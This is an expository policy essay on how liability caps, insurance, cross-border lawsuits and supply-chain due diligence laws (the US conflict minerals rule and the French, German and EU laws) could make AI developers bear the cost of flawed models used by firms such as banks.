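Suppose a bank owes $2 million to applicants whom its AI loan assistant wrongly rejected. The bank pays the assistant's vendor $60,000 a year, and their contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees. The bank can recover at most $60,000, or 3% of its loss, so it bears at least $1.94 million itself. If the vendor spends $6,000 of the bank's fee on the underlying model, and its contract with the model's developer has the same kind of cap, the vendor can recover at most $6,000 from the developer, or 0.3% of the bank's loss.

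A cap can also change whether a developer fixes a flaw. Suppose a developer sells directly to 200 such banks, and each year a flaw costs five of them $2 million each. Fixing it would cost $5 million a year.

| Cap for each bank | What the developer owes in a year | Do these claims alone justify the fix? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | Yes |
| $60,000, a year's fees | $300,000 | No |
| $1 million, almost 17 years' fees | $5 million | Just |

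The banks can still influence the developer through the price. With the $60,000 cap, the five banks that suffer losses bear $9.7 million in total, an expected loss of $48,500 for each of the 200 banks. The 200 would together pay up to $9.7 million more for a model without the flaw, if they could tell that the flaw was gone. A cap therefore does the most damage when buyers cannot judge safety for themselves. A developer that offered to pay for failures would give buyers some evidence that it trusted its model.

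A contractual cap on liability binds only the parties who agreed to it. A publisher that an AI overview falsely links to fraud has not agreed to one, so direct lawsuits from such third parties can cost a developer far more than claims by its customers.

Regulators can strengthen the buyer's bargaining position. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to obtain inspection and audit rights from suppliers of technology that supports critical or important functions. If the loan assistant falls into that category, the Lisbon bank can tell the vendor that the law forbids it to sign a contract without those rights. The audit will cover the model only if the vendor has similar rights from the developer.

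### Insurance

Insurance pays the victim more reliably, but does not by itself make the developer bear the loss. An insurer that covers the bank's $2 million generally takes over the bank's claim against the vendor, which is still subject to the cap. The insurer's other customers then share the cost through their premiums. The developer is affected only if the insurer charges more for an unsafe model or refuses to cover firms that use it.

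An insurer can judge a model better than a single bank can, because it sees claims from many firms. Suppose an insurer charges $60,000 a year to cover a bank that uses a flawed model and $10,000 to cover one that uses a corrected version. The bank then knows that the corrected model is worth $50,000 a year more, even if nobody there understands the flaw.

But a shared model also makes the risk hard to insure. With 200 premiums of $60,000, the insurer collects $12 million and can pay for five losses a year. If a faulty update caused the same loss at all 200 banks, the insurer would owe $400 million.

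Some insurers prefer not to cover AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) says insurers, courts and regulators are making businesses pay for chatbots' invented answers. Without cover, a large bank has more reason to demand a safer model, but a start-up may go bankrupt and leave the victim with nothing.

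Other insurers examine the product before they cover it. Armilla began selling AI policies through the Lloyd's of London insurance market in 2025. It assesses a model first and pays if the model later performs worse than expected, so a flaw known from the start may not be covered. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. This combination comes closest to the mechanism that deployer states need, since a bank could require its vendor to pass the audit without having to design a test. But the audit covers the vendor's agent, and the vendor may have little influence over how the model's developer trains it or contains it during tests.

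Lawmakers who want to impose strict liability on deployers need to consider whether those firms can buy insurance. Blycha and colleagues, who propose a technical system for tracing legal responsibility for AI agents, warn that firms may avoid using agents if they cannot manage or insure the risks. Fewer sales would put pressure on developers, but careful developers would lose customers along with careless ones.

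### Collecting from a developer abroad

Suppose a rejected loan applicant in Chile sues the American developer in a Chilean court. The court must first accept that it has jurisdiction. The applicant must then formally deliver the court papers in the United States, which may require help from the authorities there. If the applicant wins but the developer owns nothing in Chile, the applicant must then ask an American court to enforce the judgment.

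The United States has no general treaty that obliges its courts to enforce foreign judgments. Most U.S. states will enforce a foreign award of damages if the foreign court was fair and had jurisdiction over the defendant, but they generally won't collect a foreign government's fines. A developer that sold access to its model only to an American vendor could argue that Chilean courts lacked jurisdiction because it never did business in Chile.

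The bank may have an easier route if its contract provides for arbitration. More than 170 countries have joined a 1958 convention under which their courts enforce foreign arbitration awards. But the arbitrators would normally apply the cap, so the bank might spend more on lawyers than the $60,000 it could win.

The Munich publisher faced fewer obstacles. Under EU rules, it could sue in Munich because its main interests were there. Those rules cover defendants based in the EU, so the publisher presumably sued one of Google's European companies. The court refused to limit its order to Germany, as Vetrugno notes, and it can order the detention of the company's managers if it cannot collect a fine. Schneier mentions a similar dispute in Ontario, Canada, where the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing because a Google summary falsely identified him as a sex offender.

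Victims can also try suing in the developer's home courts. On 22 June 2026, Judge Lin rejected Workday's argument that California's discrimination laws do not protect people outside the state who apply for jobs elsewhere, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She reasoned that Workday had allegedly taken part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that she called the company's position "odd" because it would expose Workday to the laws of every state and of countries around the world.

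If other judges follow her, a foreign applicant could sue where the company keeps its money and would not have to get the judgment enforced in another country. But the applicant would need an American lawyer, and California law would set the standard, which Chile's parliament could not raise.

Courts and customers may have no way to penalise a developer of open-weight models. Suppose the Chilean bank's vendor downloads a free model from a small foreign laboratory and runs it on its own servers. The licence will typically disclaim all warranties. The laboratory receives no fees, so a liability cap based on fees would be zero, and it loses no income if Chilean firms stop using the model. If it also has no assets in Chile, the applicant will probably have to collect from the bank or its vendor. Some large companies that publish open-weight models sell other products abroad, and a court may be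 able to seize their assets there.

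## The American conflict minerals rule

In 2010 the United States tried to cut off money for the armed groups that control or tax many of the mines in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). It had little hope of suing the groups or the traders who dealt with them. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act instead required companies listed on American stock exchanges to investigate where the tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold in their products came from and to publish what they found. Moreau-Kastler (2026), in *No Blood in my Mobile*, calls this the world's first mandatory due diligence policy for supply chains. It is also probably the best-measured case of a duty on buyers affecting producers abroad.

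### What a company must do

Suppose an American company sells phones that contain tantalum. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, adopted detailed rules in 2012, and companies filed their first reports in 2014. The phone company has to take these steps:

1. **Check whether the rule applies.** It covers companies that file reports with the SEC, including foreign ones, if they make products that need any of the four metals, or pay others to make them.
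2. **Ask where the metals came from.** The company must make a reasonable inquiry, in good faith, into whether they came from the DRC or one of its nine neighbours. Congress included the neighbours because smugglers could otherwise relabel Congolese ore as Rwandan or Ugandan.
3. **Investigate further if they may have come from there.** The company must try to trace the metals back through the smelters that processed them, following a recognised method such as the OECD's guidance.
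4. **Publish the result.** Every company files a short form. If the investigation leaves reason to believe that the metals came from the region, the company adds a Conflict Minerals Report, which lists the products, the smelters, the countries of origin and its efforts to find the mine.

A company that calls its products "DRC conflict-free" also needs an independent audit.

The rule lets companies buy from mines that pay militias. A company that discovers it has done so only has to report it, as Kavanagh explains in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*. The SEC can act against a company that files a false report or doesn't investigate in good faith. Otherwise, enforcement depends on campaigners, journalists and investors to read the reports and embarrass the companies. In New York, employers could avoid embarrassment by deciding that the hiring law did not cover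 them. A phone maker has less room to decide that the minerals rule doesn't cover it, because whether its products contain tantalum is a question of fact.

### What remains of the duty since 2017

According to the SEC's record, the 2017 change was narrower than Moreau-Kastler's account, in which the Trump administration repealed mandatory reporting. Business groups had challenged the rule in court. In 2014 and again in 2015, a federal appeals court held that forcing companies to state that their products had not been found "DRC conflict free" violated the First Amendment. Higgins (2014), then a senior SEC official, noted that the court rejected the groups' other challenges.

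When the case ended in April 2017, SEC staff announced that they would not recommend enforcement against companies that filed only the short form. Morrison (2017) reproduces their statement in *Corp Fin Posts Update on Conflict Minerals Disclosure Compliance/Enforcement*. Companies may leave out the Conflict Minerals Report and the audit but must still file the form, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *SEC Issues Statement on Conflict Minerals Rule*. The policy still applied in 2026, according to Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026*. In practice, this makes the third step close to voluntary, though the first two are still compulsory.

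Many companies have continued to do more than the minimum. In Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues' *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (2024), the number of companies that named their smelters fell only from 554 in 2016 to 512 in 2018. A recent example is the *Conflict Minerals Report* (2026) of Sight Sciences, a medical device maker. A company that already has a system for questioning suppliers saves little by dropping it, and might have to explain to campaigners why it stopped.

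*Conflict Minerals* (2024), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined a random sample of the 1,017 filings made in 2023, nine years after the first reports. About 62% of the companies that carried out due diligence could not determine where their minerals came from.

The rule may not last. In June 2026 two senior House Republicans asked the president to let the SEC lift or overhaul it, according to Ripon Advance's *Hill, Huizenga call on Trump to help reinforce U.S. access* (2026). They argued that the rule weakens American access to minerals and helps China gain influence over Central Africa's mines.

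### The cost to companies

Moreau-Kastler matched 1,277 of the 1,621 companies that filed under the rule to financial data and compared them with other listed companies in the same industries. After Congress passed the act, the regulated companies' sales fell by about 3% relative to the others, and their administrative costs per dollar of sales rose by 4.2%.

The fall in sales is probably not all due to the rule. The 1,621 companies had combined sales of more than $9 trillion a year, so a 3% fall would come to about $270 billion, which is more than a disclosure requirement is likely to cause. Companies that reported no metals from the region also lost at least as much in sales as those that had to investigate further.

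Moreau-Kastler's estimate that the rule adds about $30,000 a year to an average firm's administrative costs appears to contain a unit error. She applies a 2.8% rise to administrative costs of $1.08 million, but the companies' sales averaged more than $5 billion. If the true base is $1.08 billion, the same rise would be $30 million a year, which is far too much for paperwork and suggests that the comparison also picks up other changes. The SEC's forecast is a safer guide. The agency expected companies to spend a total of $3 billion to $4 billion setting up their systems, and then $34,000 to $101,000 each per year.

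The estimates of how costs varied between companies are more believable than the estimates of their size. Costs rose most for companies with many metal suppliers and for those closer to the mines in the supply chain. A bank with one AI vendor would have much less to investigate than a phone maker, whose supplier list may include hundreds of smelters.

### How far exports fell

Moreau-Kastler measured the effect on trade with a triple difference. She compared the change in the region's exports of tin, tantalum and tungsten, relative to its exports of other minerals, with the same relative change in the rest of the world. For example, if the region's exports of the three metals fell from $100 million to $60 million while its exports of other minerals rose from $100 million to $150 million, exports of the three metals would be 60% lower than if they had kept pace. If both groups grew equally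 fast elsewhere, the estimated effect would be a 60% fall, although exports actually fell by 40%. The comparison removes the effects of shocks that hit all of the region's mines, such as a war, and shocks that hit one metal everywhere, such as a slump in demand for tin.

Using trade data for 2006 to 2017, she found that exports of the three metals from the region fell by 76.5% after 2010, while other producers' exports rose by 22%. She left out gold because Switzerland, which dominated the trade, did not fully report it.

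The 76.5% fall covers only exports to countries that are not legal havens (jurisdictions whose secrecy or weak rules hide where goods came from). Across all destinations, she estimates a fall of about 58%, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The 76.5% is also a relative fall, as in the example. The actual volume of exports dropped to 60% of its 2009 level in 2011 and had recovered by 2017, while the region's other mineral exports grew steadily.

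Even so, the change reached far beyond the companies that had to file. Exports to the United States fell by 64%, and many other importers cut their purchases by similar amounts, including Japan, China and Indonesia, where many smelters that supply American companies operate. These smelters had no duty under American law, but one in Japan that wanted its tantalum to end up in American phones had to give satisfactory answers to the phone company's questions. To keep buying Congolese ore for other customers, it would have had to run a separate production line. This is a de facto Brussels effect, produced by an American rule.

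### Leaving the region

Exports began to fall in 2010 and 2011, before the SEC had published its rules and about three years before any company filed a report, so required due diligence cannot explain the early fall. Some of the fall was due to the Congolese government's ban on small-scale mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011. But the fall lasted long after the ban, and Moreau-Kastler attributes the early part mainly to reputation. Campaigners had linked all minerals from the area with rape and murder, and buyers could not easily tell a peaceful mine's ore from a militia's.

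The rule also encouraged buyers to leave the region. A phone company that can show that none of its tantalum comes from there only has to file the short form, while one that buys from a well-run Congolese mine has to trace the ore, write a longer report and perhaps answer questions from journalists. Some companies therefore told their suppliers to avoid the region, which is cheaper than checking each mine and protects the company just as well.

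How easily buyers could leave the region depended on the metal. Before the act, the region produced about 34% of the world's tantalum but only 3.6% of its tin and 2.9% of its tungsten. Tin buyers could leave with little disruption, while tantalum buyers had to compete for the rest of the world's supply. The price of imported goods containing tantalum rose by about 9% in the United States.

Miners in the region bore much of the burden. In a simulation of world trade, Moreau-Kastler estimated that the rule lowered the price of the three metals at the region's mines by about 16%. Pass-through was high, but cooperatives that had never paid a militia lost customers along with mines run by militias. Many local exporters could not meet the new certification requirements, and peaceful mines had little reason to prove they were peaceful if buyers were refusing everything from the region anyway.

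### Routing through legal havens

Falling prices at the mines also gave traders a reason to evade the rule, since anyone who could hide the ore's origin could buy it cheaply and sell it at the world price. Moreau-Kastler scored 191 territories on the secrecy of their financial systems, companies and domestic rules, and on how little they cooperate with foreign investigators. She classed the most opaque quarter as legal havens. The average share of the region's exports of the three metals that went to these havens rose from 41% before 2010 to 56% afterwards.

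She estimates that routing through these places accounts for 18% of the fall in exports to other countries. For every $100 of metal that the region would otherwise have sold to ordinary destinations, sales fell by $76.50. About $13.70 of that, or 18%, moved to the legal havens. Without the havens, the fall would have been about $62.80. The 2026 paper's estimate replaces the earlier figure of 24% from *Supply Chain Due Diligence* (Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin, 2025).

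The havens that bought more of the metals were mainly Switzerland, Luxembourg, Liechtenstein and Malaysia, where companies also process metal. Sales to Hong Kong and Dubai, which are better known as places to hide a trade, fell about as much as sales to the United States. Secrecy seems to have been more useful in places that also had smelters, because a smelter can blend ore from several countries so that nobody can separate it afterwards.

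Some of the metal then probably reached the companies that the rule was meant to restrain. After 2010, American imports of the three metals from legal havens roughly doubled relative to the havens' other exports. The havens also sold more to countries with many smelters that supply American companies. They could have sent the Americans only clean metal and sold the Congolese metal elsewhere, but Moreau-Kastler found several cases in which a haven exported more of a metal to these countries than it had imported from outside the region. Unless the haven mined the difference itself, some of that metal must have come from the DRC or its neighbours.

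Despite these leaks, most of the lost trade did not return by another route. Even with an escape rate of 18%, the rule is strong compared with New York's hiring law. There is more serious doubt about whether it achieved its purpose.

### Few smelters, many mines

Phone companies cannot inspect mines. A Congolese official told GAO that the DRC has 4,000 to 5,000 mines that produce the four minerals, many of them small and informal. There are far fewer smelters. Before the rule, public lists included about 180 worldwide, according to Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin. Companies' reports under the rule revealed 1,041 smelters and refiners that each supplied at least ten of the reporting companies. Baik and colleagues, who kept only names they could match to an industry database, worked with 301. By either count, the supply chain narrows at the smelters, with thousands of mines on one side and more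 than a thousand listed companies on the other.

The smelter is also the last point at which anyone can check where ore came from, because melting destroys the chemical traces of its origin. An industry programme, the Responsible Minerals Initiative, therefore audits smelters to establish whether they buy only from mines that do not finance armed groups. It publishes a list of the smelters that pass, so hundreds of companies can rely on a single audit. The phone company can then act as a bouncer in Kraakman's sense by asking which smelters its suppliers use and comparing the names with the list.

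Baik and colleagues found that smelters gained customers by becoming certified. About 23 more companies listed a smelter once it had a certificate, and the average certified smelter was listed by 291. The average share of certified smelters on companies' lists rose from 45% in 2014 to 82% in 2018. The 82% figure probably makes the rule look more effective than it was, because fewer than half of the companies named their smelters at all, and those with good lists had more reason to publish them. New York's employers likewise had more reason to publish their bias audits when the results were good.

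Publicity had a measurable but small effect. When people downloaded a company's report 100 more times in a year, the company's share of certified smelters was later about one percentage point higher. The average report had 84 downloads.

### Did the rule reduce violence?

Congress wanted to reduce exports only as a means of reducing violence. Three early studies (Parker and Vadheim 2017; Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt 2018; Bloem 2023) found more conflict in the region after 2010 and concluded that the act had made matters worse. Baik and colleagues later found that violent incidents in mining regions fell by about 35% relative to other regions once companies had begun to report. GAO, using data up to 2022, found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in the eastern DRC.

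| Study | Place and period | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parker and Vadheim; Stoop and colleagues | Eastern DRC, soon after 2010 | Years before the act | More conflict |
| Bloem | DRC and its neighbours, after 2010 | Countries outside the rule | More conflict |
| Baik and colleagues | DRC and its neighbours, 2015 to 2019 | 2010 to 2014, areas without mines, and other African countries | About 35% fewer incidents in mining regions |
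| GAO | Eastern DRC, up to 2022 | Years back to 2004 | No fall; violence spread around gold mines |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compare different periods. Suppose a mining area had 100 violent incidents a year before 2010, 150 a year from 2011 to 2014 and 110 a year after that, while violence elsewhere stayed level. A study comparing the first two periods would find a 50% rise, and one comparing the last two would find a 27% fall. Both would be correct, and the area would still be slightly more violent than before the act. Baik and colleagues chose 2014 as the dividing line because companies could not trace their minerals until then. That is a reasonable way to measure the added effect of reporting, but it leaves out any harm buyers did by leaving the region in the first four years.

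Baik and colleagues caution that violence in the region's mining areas may have stayed about the same while it rose around mines in other African countries. Because the method compares the region with those countries, it counts this as an improvement. Whether the rule deserves credit depends on whether violence in the DRC would otherwise have risen as fast as it did elsewhere.

The studies also looked at different mines. Baik and colleagues based their main result on a map of large industrial mines, although most mining of these metals in the DRC is small-scale, and armed groups control or tax most of the sites. When they used a map of small mines in the eastern DRC instead, they found less conflict after 2014 where people mined tin, tantalum and tungsten, and weak evidence of more conflict where people mined gold.

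GAO likewise found that violence had spread around small gold mines. Gold is easier to carry and smuggle than the other three metals, and most Congolese gold goes to jewellers in the Middle East and Asia, whom the SEC does not regulate. The evidence fairly consistently suggests that armed groups that lost income from the other metals moved towards gold, which buyers could not trace.

None of the studies can provide much evidence about peace in general, because minerals are only one cause of the fighting. GAO counted 66 battles in the eastern DRC in 2010, 338 in 2014 and 1,237 in 2022. It links the increase since 2017 to new and stronger armed groups and shifting alliances, including the return of the rebel group M23, which UN experts say Rwanda's army has supported. The SEC disputed some of GAO's findings and methods. GAO made adjustments, but its conclusions changed little.

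The early studies are also hard to interpret because the government's mining ban hit the same provinces at the same time. Still, the rule could plausibly have added to the violence, because a miner who loses his income has less to lose by joining a militia. The rule clearly changed who bought the region's metals and may have reduced violence around some mines after 2014, but it has not made the eastern DRC safer.

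### Smelters and AI developers

Leading AI developers are like smelters in that there are few of them, they sell to many firms through intermediaries, and much of the evidence about a model can't be obtained after the model leaves the developer. If an independent body audited how a developer trains its models and contains them during tests, every bank that used those models could rely on the result. The Chilean bank would only have to ask its vendor which model the loan assistant uses and check the name against a list.

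But a smelter can earn its certificate by buying different ore. The violence happens at somebody else's mine, and the smelter's product stays the same. An AI developer would have to change its own work, which may be slower and more expensive. The auditor's job is also harder, because there is no test for alignment as definite as the origin of a sack of ore, even when smugglers hide that origin.

Buyers of metal can also switch suppliers more easily than buyers of AI models can. Certified tin works as well as any other tin, while a bank that changes models has to test its loan assistant again and may end up with a worse one. An AI developer without a certificate is therefore less likely to lose customers, and the developer of a free open-weight model has no sales to lose.

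AI buyers could easily develop the same habit of avoiding whatever is hard to check. The Chilean bank, nervous about a due diligence duty, might refuse models from small or unfamiliar developers, or from whole countries. A careful start-up in Brazil would then lose customers for the same reason as a peaceful Congolese mine, and a large developer with a good legal department would gain them. A law could reduce this risk by accepting a certificate from any developer that passes the audit, and by making the audit cheap enough for small developers to afford.

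The American rule worked through companies with more than $9 trillion in sales, whose suppliers needed to keep them as customers. Chile's banks have far less influence over an American AI developer.

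## French, German and EU due diligence laws

The American minerals rule lets a company buy from a mine that pays a militia, as long as the company reports what it found. France, Germany and the EU have since adopted laws that also require large companies to act on what they find. These laws apply to almost anything a company buys, including services.

For example, a German supermarket chain that buys bananas from a plantation in Ecuador must identify the risks in its supply chain, such as unpaid wages or aircraft spraying pesticide over workers. It must then try to prevent the most serious ones. If harm has already happened, the chain must try to end it and help the workers get a remedy. It must also keep a record and usually publish a report. The duty is to make a serious effort, so the chain has probably complied if it pressed the plantation and failed, but it has not complied if it never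 asked.

### Courts, an agency and national authorities

France's 2017 law covers companies with more than 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide. Each must carry out a due diligence plan that also covers its subcontractors and suppliers, according to the University of Glasgow's *The French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2025). No agency checks the plans, but a trade union or charity can give the company formal notice and, three months later, ask a court to order it to comply. Victims can sue for damages if they prove that the company's failure to comply caused their harm. In 2023 a Paris court ordered the postal company La Poste to map its risks more precisely, but refused to dictate how it should reduce them.

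The Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA) enforces Germany's act, which took effect in 2023. Companies must analyse the risks at their direct suppliers every year, but need to look at indirect suppliers only if they learn of possible abuses, according to ESG Today's *Germany’s New Coalition Government Eliminates Sustainability Due Diligence Law*. The act created no new right to damages, but Kolev-Schaefer and Neligan (2024), in *Data-based results on the effects of the German Supply Chain Act*, point out that it lets German unions and charities represent foreign workers in court.

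The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) requires every member state to pass a similar law and appoint an authority to enforce it.

| | France | Germany | EU directive, as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 2017 | 2023 | July 2029 |
| **Companies covered** | Over 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide | Over 1,000 employees in Germany (3,000 in the first year) | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover; foreign companies with over €1.5 billion turnover in the EU |
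| **Who enforces it** | Courts, once somebody sues | BAFA | National authorities |
| **Penalties** | Payments set by a court until the company complies | Up to 2% of turnover; up to three years' exclusion from public contracts | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| **Damages for victims** | Yes, under ordinary civil law | Only under other laws | Each member state decides |

### How the EU narrowed its directive

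The 2024 version of the directive covered companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million. It gave victims a right to damages across the EU and required member states to set maximum fines of at least 5% of turnover. Directive (EU) 2026/470, which the Council of the EU adopted on 24 February 2026, raised the thresholds, removed the EU-wide right to damages and capped fines at 3%. It also dropped the duty to adopt a climate plan, according to Regulation Tomorrow. Member states now have until 26 July 2028 to write the directive into national law, a year later than before, and companies must comply by July 2029.

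The amended directive also limits how much a company must investigate. The company starts with reasonably available information and investigates in depth only where harm is most likely and most severe, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* (2026).

Supporters of narrowing cite cost and the limits of what companies can realistically know. Kolev-Schaefer and Neligan, of the employer-funded German Economic Institute (IW), give the example of a company with ten direct suppliers that each have ten suppliers of their own. That company has 110 firms to check, and most supply chains are longer. They add that competitors outside the EU often have no such duty, and that companies may leave poor countries, whose workers would then lose their jobs. The institute's magazine welcomed the amendments but warned that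 even the weaker directive could reduce imports from developing countries (iwd's *Vereinfachtes Lieferkettengesetz geht in die richtige Richtung* (2025)).

Supporters of the original directive reply that buyers can use long supply chains to escape blame unless the law makes them responsible. Many of them became convinced that voluntary promises were not enough after a factory building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013, killing more than a thousand people.

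According to customs records analysed in *The Limits of Local Laws in Global Supply Chains* (Koetter, Ludolph and colleagues, 2025), the 481 German firms with more than 3,000 employees accounted for nearly 20% of the country's imports in 2019. The higher threshold of 5,000 employees therefore probably leaves out more than four-fifths of imports, including those of the smaller firms that buy a larger share of their goods from risky places. But a supplier is much more likely to change its practices for a large customer. Firms with more than 1,000 employees imported an average of €22 million a year from high-risk sources, compared with €375,000 for smaller firms.

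### Germany's act without enforcement

The German act is still in force, but the government has been winding down its enforcement without waiting for parliament to change the law. In September 2025 ministers proposed a bill that would end companies' annual reports but keep their duty to document what they do, according to the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes*. Later that month, the economics ministry told BAFA to pursue only "serious" violations. Although the law still required annual reports, BAFA switched off the online form for filing them in November, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change* (2026).

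Parliament debated the bill in January 2026 but had not voted on it by August, according to ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck*. The ministry admitted to ZDF that 83 of the 101 posts in BAFA's supply chain division were filled, and that only 38 of those dealt with checking supply chains.

In July Germany's governing parties agreed to copy the EU directive "one to one". The act would then apply to only 150 companies, according to the headline of van Rinsum's *Reformpaket der Koalition* (2026). *Umsetzung der Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive nach der Omnibus-I-Richtlinie* (Grabosch, 2026), a legal opinion for a campaign that supports the act, argues that international and EU law limit how far Germany can weaken existing protections. The directive itself contains a clause meant to prevent member states from using it to weaken them.

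In December the government was still working on the changes. The charities Germanwatch, Misereor and Oxfam wanted it to add a right to damages instead, according to Koch's *Lieferkettengesetz* (2026).

An agency can investigate without waiting for a victim who can afford a lawyer, which is an advantage over the French system. But a minister can restrain an agency with a letter, while a French judge doesn't take instructions from the economics ministry. A state that expects its governments to change their minds may therefore want enforcement by both an agency and the courts.

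### What the law cost French companies

France's law is old enough for researchers to study its long-term effects on companies. Reinsberg and Steinert (2025) used data on more than 11,000 French firms to compare those the law covers with similar firms it doesn't. According to the University of Glasgow, the covered firms had some higher costs at first but were just as likely to be profitable. The law covers only a few hundred companies, so the study might have missed a small drop in profitability. It is therefore stronger evidence that due diligence doesn't do companies serious financial harm than that it costs them nothing.

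Durach and Wang (2025) even found a benefit. They used a method called synthetic control to compare 73 listed French companies with firms from eight other European countries from 2006 to 2023. For a French carmaker, for instance, researchers might combine several foreign carmakers, weighted so that their average costs matched the French firm's before 2017. Any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect of the law. Costs rose in the first year, but in the long run the ratio of costs to sales fell by about 10%, according to ESCP Business School's *Concerns over the EU Supply Chain Act appear overstated*.

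That is a surprisingly large gain. A firm that used to spend 80 cents for every euro of sales would now spend 72, so its margin would grow from 20 cents to 28. Better knowledge of suppliers could save some money, but the estimate may also include the effects of other changes in France after 2017, such as labour law reforms. Durach and Wang separated out the effect of a French anti-corruption law from the same period, but doing this for everything that changed would be hard.

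They also found that the number of suppliers stayed about the same, which ESCP Business School takes as a sign that firms did not relocate their supply chains. But the number would also stay the same if a firm replaced a supplier in Bangladesh with one in Portugal. Earlier work by Kolev and Neligan linked the law to a significant fall in France's trade with low-income countries. Neither study of company finances measured whether working conditions improved.

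### Did German buyers help suppliers or leave them?

Koetter and colleagues tested how firms reacted to the prospect of the German act. In June 2020 a newspaper published a leaked government plan to cover companies with at least 500 employees. The researchers compared 330 firms that had 500 to 600 employees, and so expected to be covered, with 299 that had 400 to 499. Both groups faced the same pandemic, so a difference between them after the leak was probably due to the plan. Customs data showed which products each firm bought from which countries, and a commercial database scored the environmental, social and governance risks of each industry in each country.

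In the six months after the leak, the larger firms' average imports of a high-risk product fell by up to 23% relative to the smaller firms', according to the paper, although its coefficients convert to between 12% and 21%. Most of the change came from firms that stopped buying a product from a country altogether. Firms that kept buying did not significantly reduce the amount. The firms' total high-risk imports did not fall significantly on average, but fell by about 19% among those audited by one of the four largest accounting companies.

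This is good evidence that a due diligence law can make buyers leave, but it covers only half a year, and the data did not identify the foreign suppliers. The firms were also reacting to a law that never directly applied to them, because the government later raised the threshold. Companies that have been subject to the act for several years may have learned to work with their suppliers instead.

Kolev-Schaefer and Neligan found that German clothing imports from China, Bangladesh and Pakistan each fell by more than 20% in the act's first eleven months, January to November 2023, compared with the same months of 2022. They argue that the law partly explains the fall, because German consumers bought almost as much clothing as before and import prices rose slightly.

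Their method cannot show that the law caused the fall, because they did not compare Germany with countries that had no such law. Germany's clothing imports from all countries fell by 14.9%. China, Bangladesh and Pakistan supplied about 48% of Germany's imported clothing in 2022, so if imports from those three fell by 20%, imports from everywhere else fell by about 10%. The act could plausibly explain at most that gap of ten percentage points, which has other possible causes. Retailers may have sold off old stock, and many were already moving production closer to Europe after the pandemic. Vietnam, whose sales held up better, benefited from falling EU tariffs. In 2023 the act also covered only companies with more than 3,000 employees. Kolev-Schaefer and Neligan call their results indicative and not conclusive.

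Their survey of 737 companies is more direct evidence, because firms reported how they had responded to the act. Among firms that the act affected directly or indirectly, 22% said they were using more suppliers or production sites in countries with high standards, and 12% said they had at least partly withdrawn from countries with weak governance or planned to. Companies that dislike a law may exaggerate its effects, but these answers fit the customs data.

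*The Impact of Due Diligence Legislation* (Schufft, 2026) collects cases in which German buyers used their influence over suppliers instead of leaving them. It draws on 21 interviews with people from unions, charities, business associations and companies. Its publishers, Germanwatch and Misereor, campaign for such laws. In one case, a haulage company withheld four months' wages from a truck driver until he complained to its German customers. In another, a German retailer in Turkey stopped fighting a union in court after unions threatened legal action under the act, and then signed a pay agreement covering nearly 1,000 workers.

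Unions at banana plantations in Ecuador and Costa Rica complained to four German supermarket chains. Two of the chains entered negotiations. Afterwards, one supplier paid workers money it owed them, and another stopped using employment agencies. According to Schufft, the other two chains have so far refused to develop effective measures with the workers.

Schufft doesn't claim that these examples give a complete picture, and campaigners have a reason to choose successes. Still, the examples show how the duty can work. In these cases, someone with a specific complaint contacted a large customer that the supplier needed to keep. The firms in the customs study bought much less and had no complaint to answer, only a general fear of future trouble, so leaving was easier.

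### How the duty reaches small suppliers

A company can pass much of the work on to its suppliers. Suppose a carmaker buys bolts from a firm with 40 employees. The carmaker sends a questionnaire about wages, safety and the origin of the steel. It also adds a contract clause that requires the bolt maker to follow a code of conduct, allow inspections and get similar promises from the steel mill. The bolt maker is far too small for the law to cover, but it could lose its best customer if it refuses.

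In the survey by Kolev-Schaefer and Neligan, 30% of firms with fewer than 50 employees and 56% of those with 50 to 249 had to report to customers because of the German act. A small firm with eight large customers may have to answer eight different questionnaires about the same factory.

The EU has tried to limit this. According to the European Parliament, companies with fewer than 1,000 employees no longer have to give larger partners more information than a voluntary reporting standard contains. The limit protects the bolt maker, but it could also give a small software vendor a reason to refuse to answer a bank's questions about AI. Leading AI developers with more than 1,000 employees could not use it.

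Companies can also rely on contract clauses instead of checking their suppliers, but a steel mill may sign anything to keep an order. A union adviser on road transport told Schufft that some German companies have hidden behind ineffective compliance reports instead of fighting exploitation.

### Taking an AI purchase through the steps

Suppose the Lisbon bank has 6,000 employees and a turnover of €2 billion, so the directive will cover it from 2029. It wants to buy the loan assistant, which a vendor has built on an American developer's model. In February 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which applies the due diligence duty, in six steps, to developers, their suppliers and firms that only use AI. *An Update on Global Regulations and New Enterprise Guidance by OECD*, from the Governance & Accountability Institute,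 notes that the guidance is voluntary.

The bank first adopts a policy. Its board decides how much risk to accept, puts a senior manager in charge and tells possible vendors what it expects. The bank can do all this without information from the developer.

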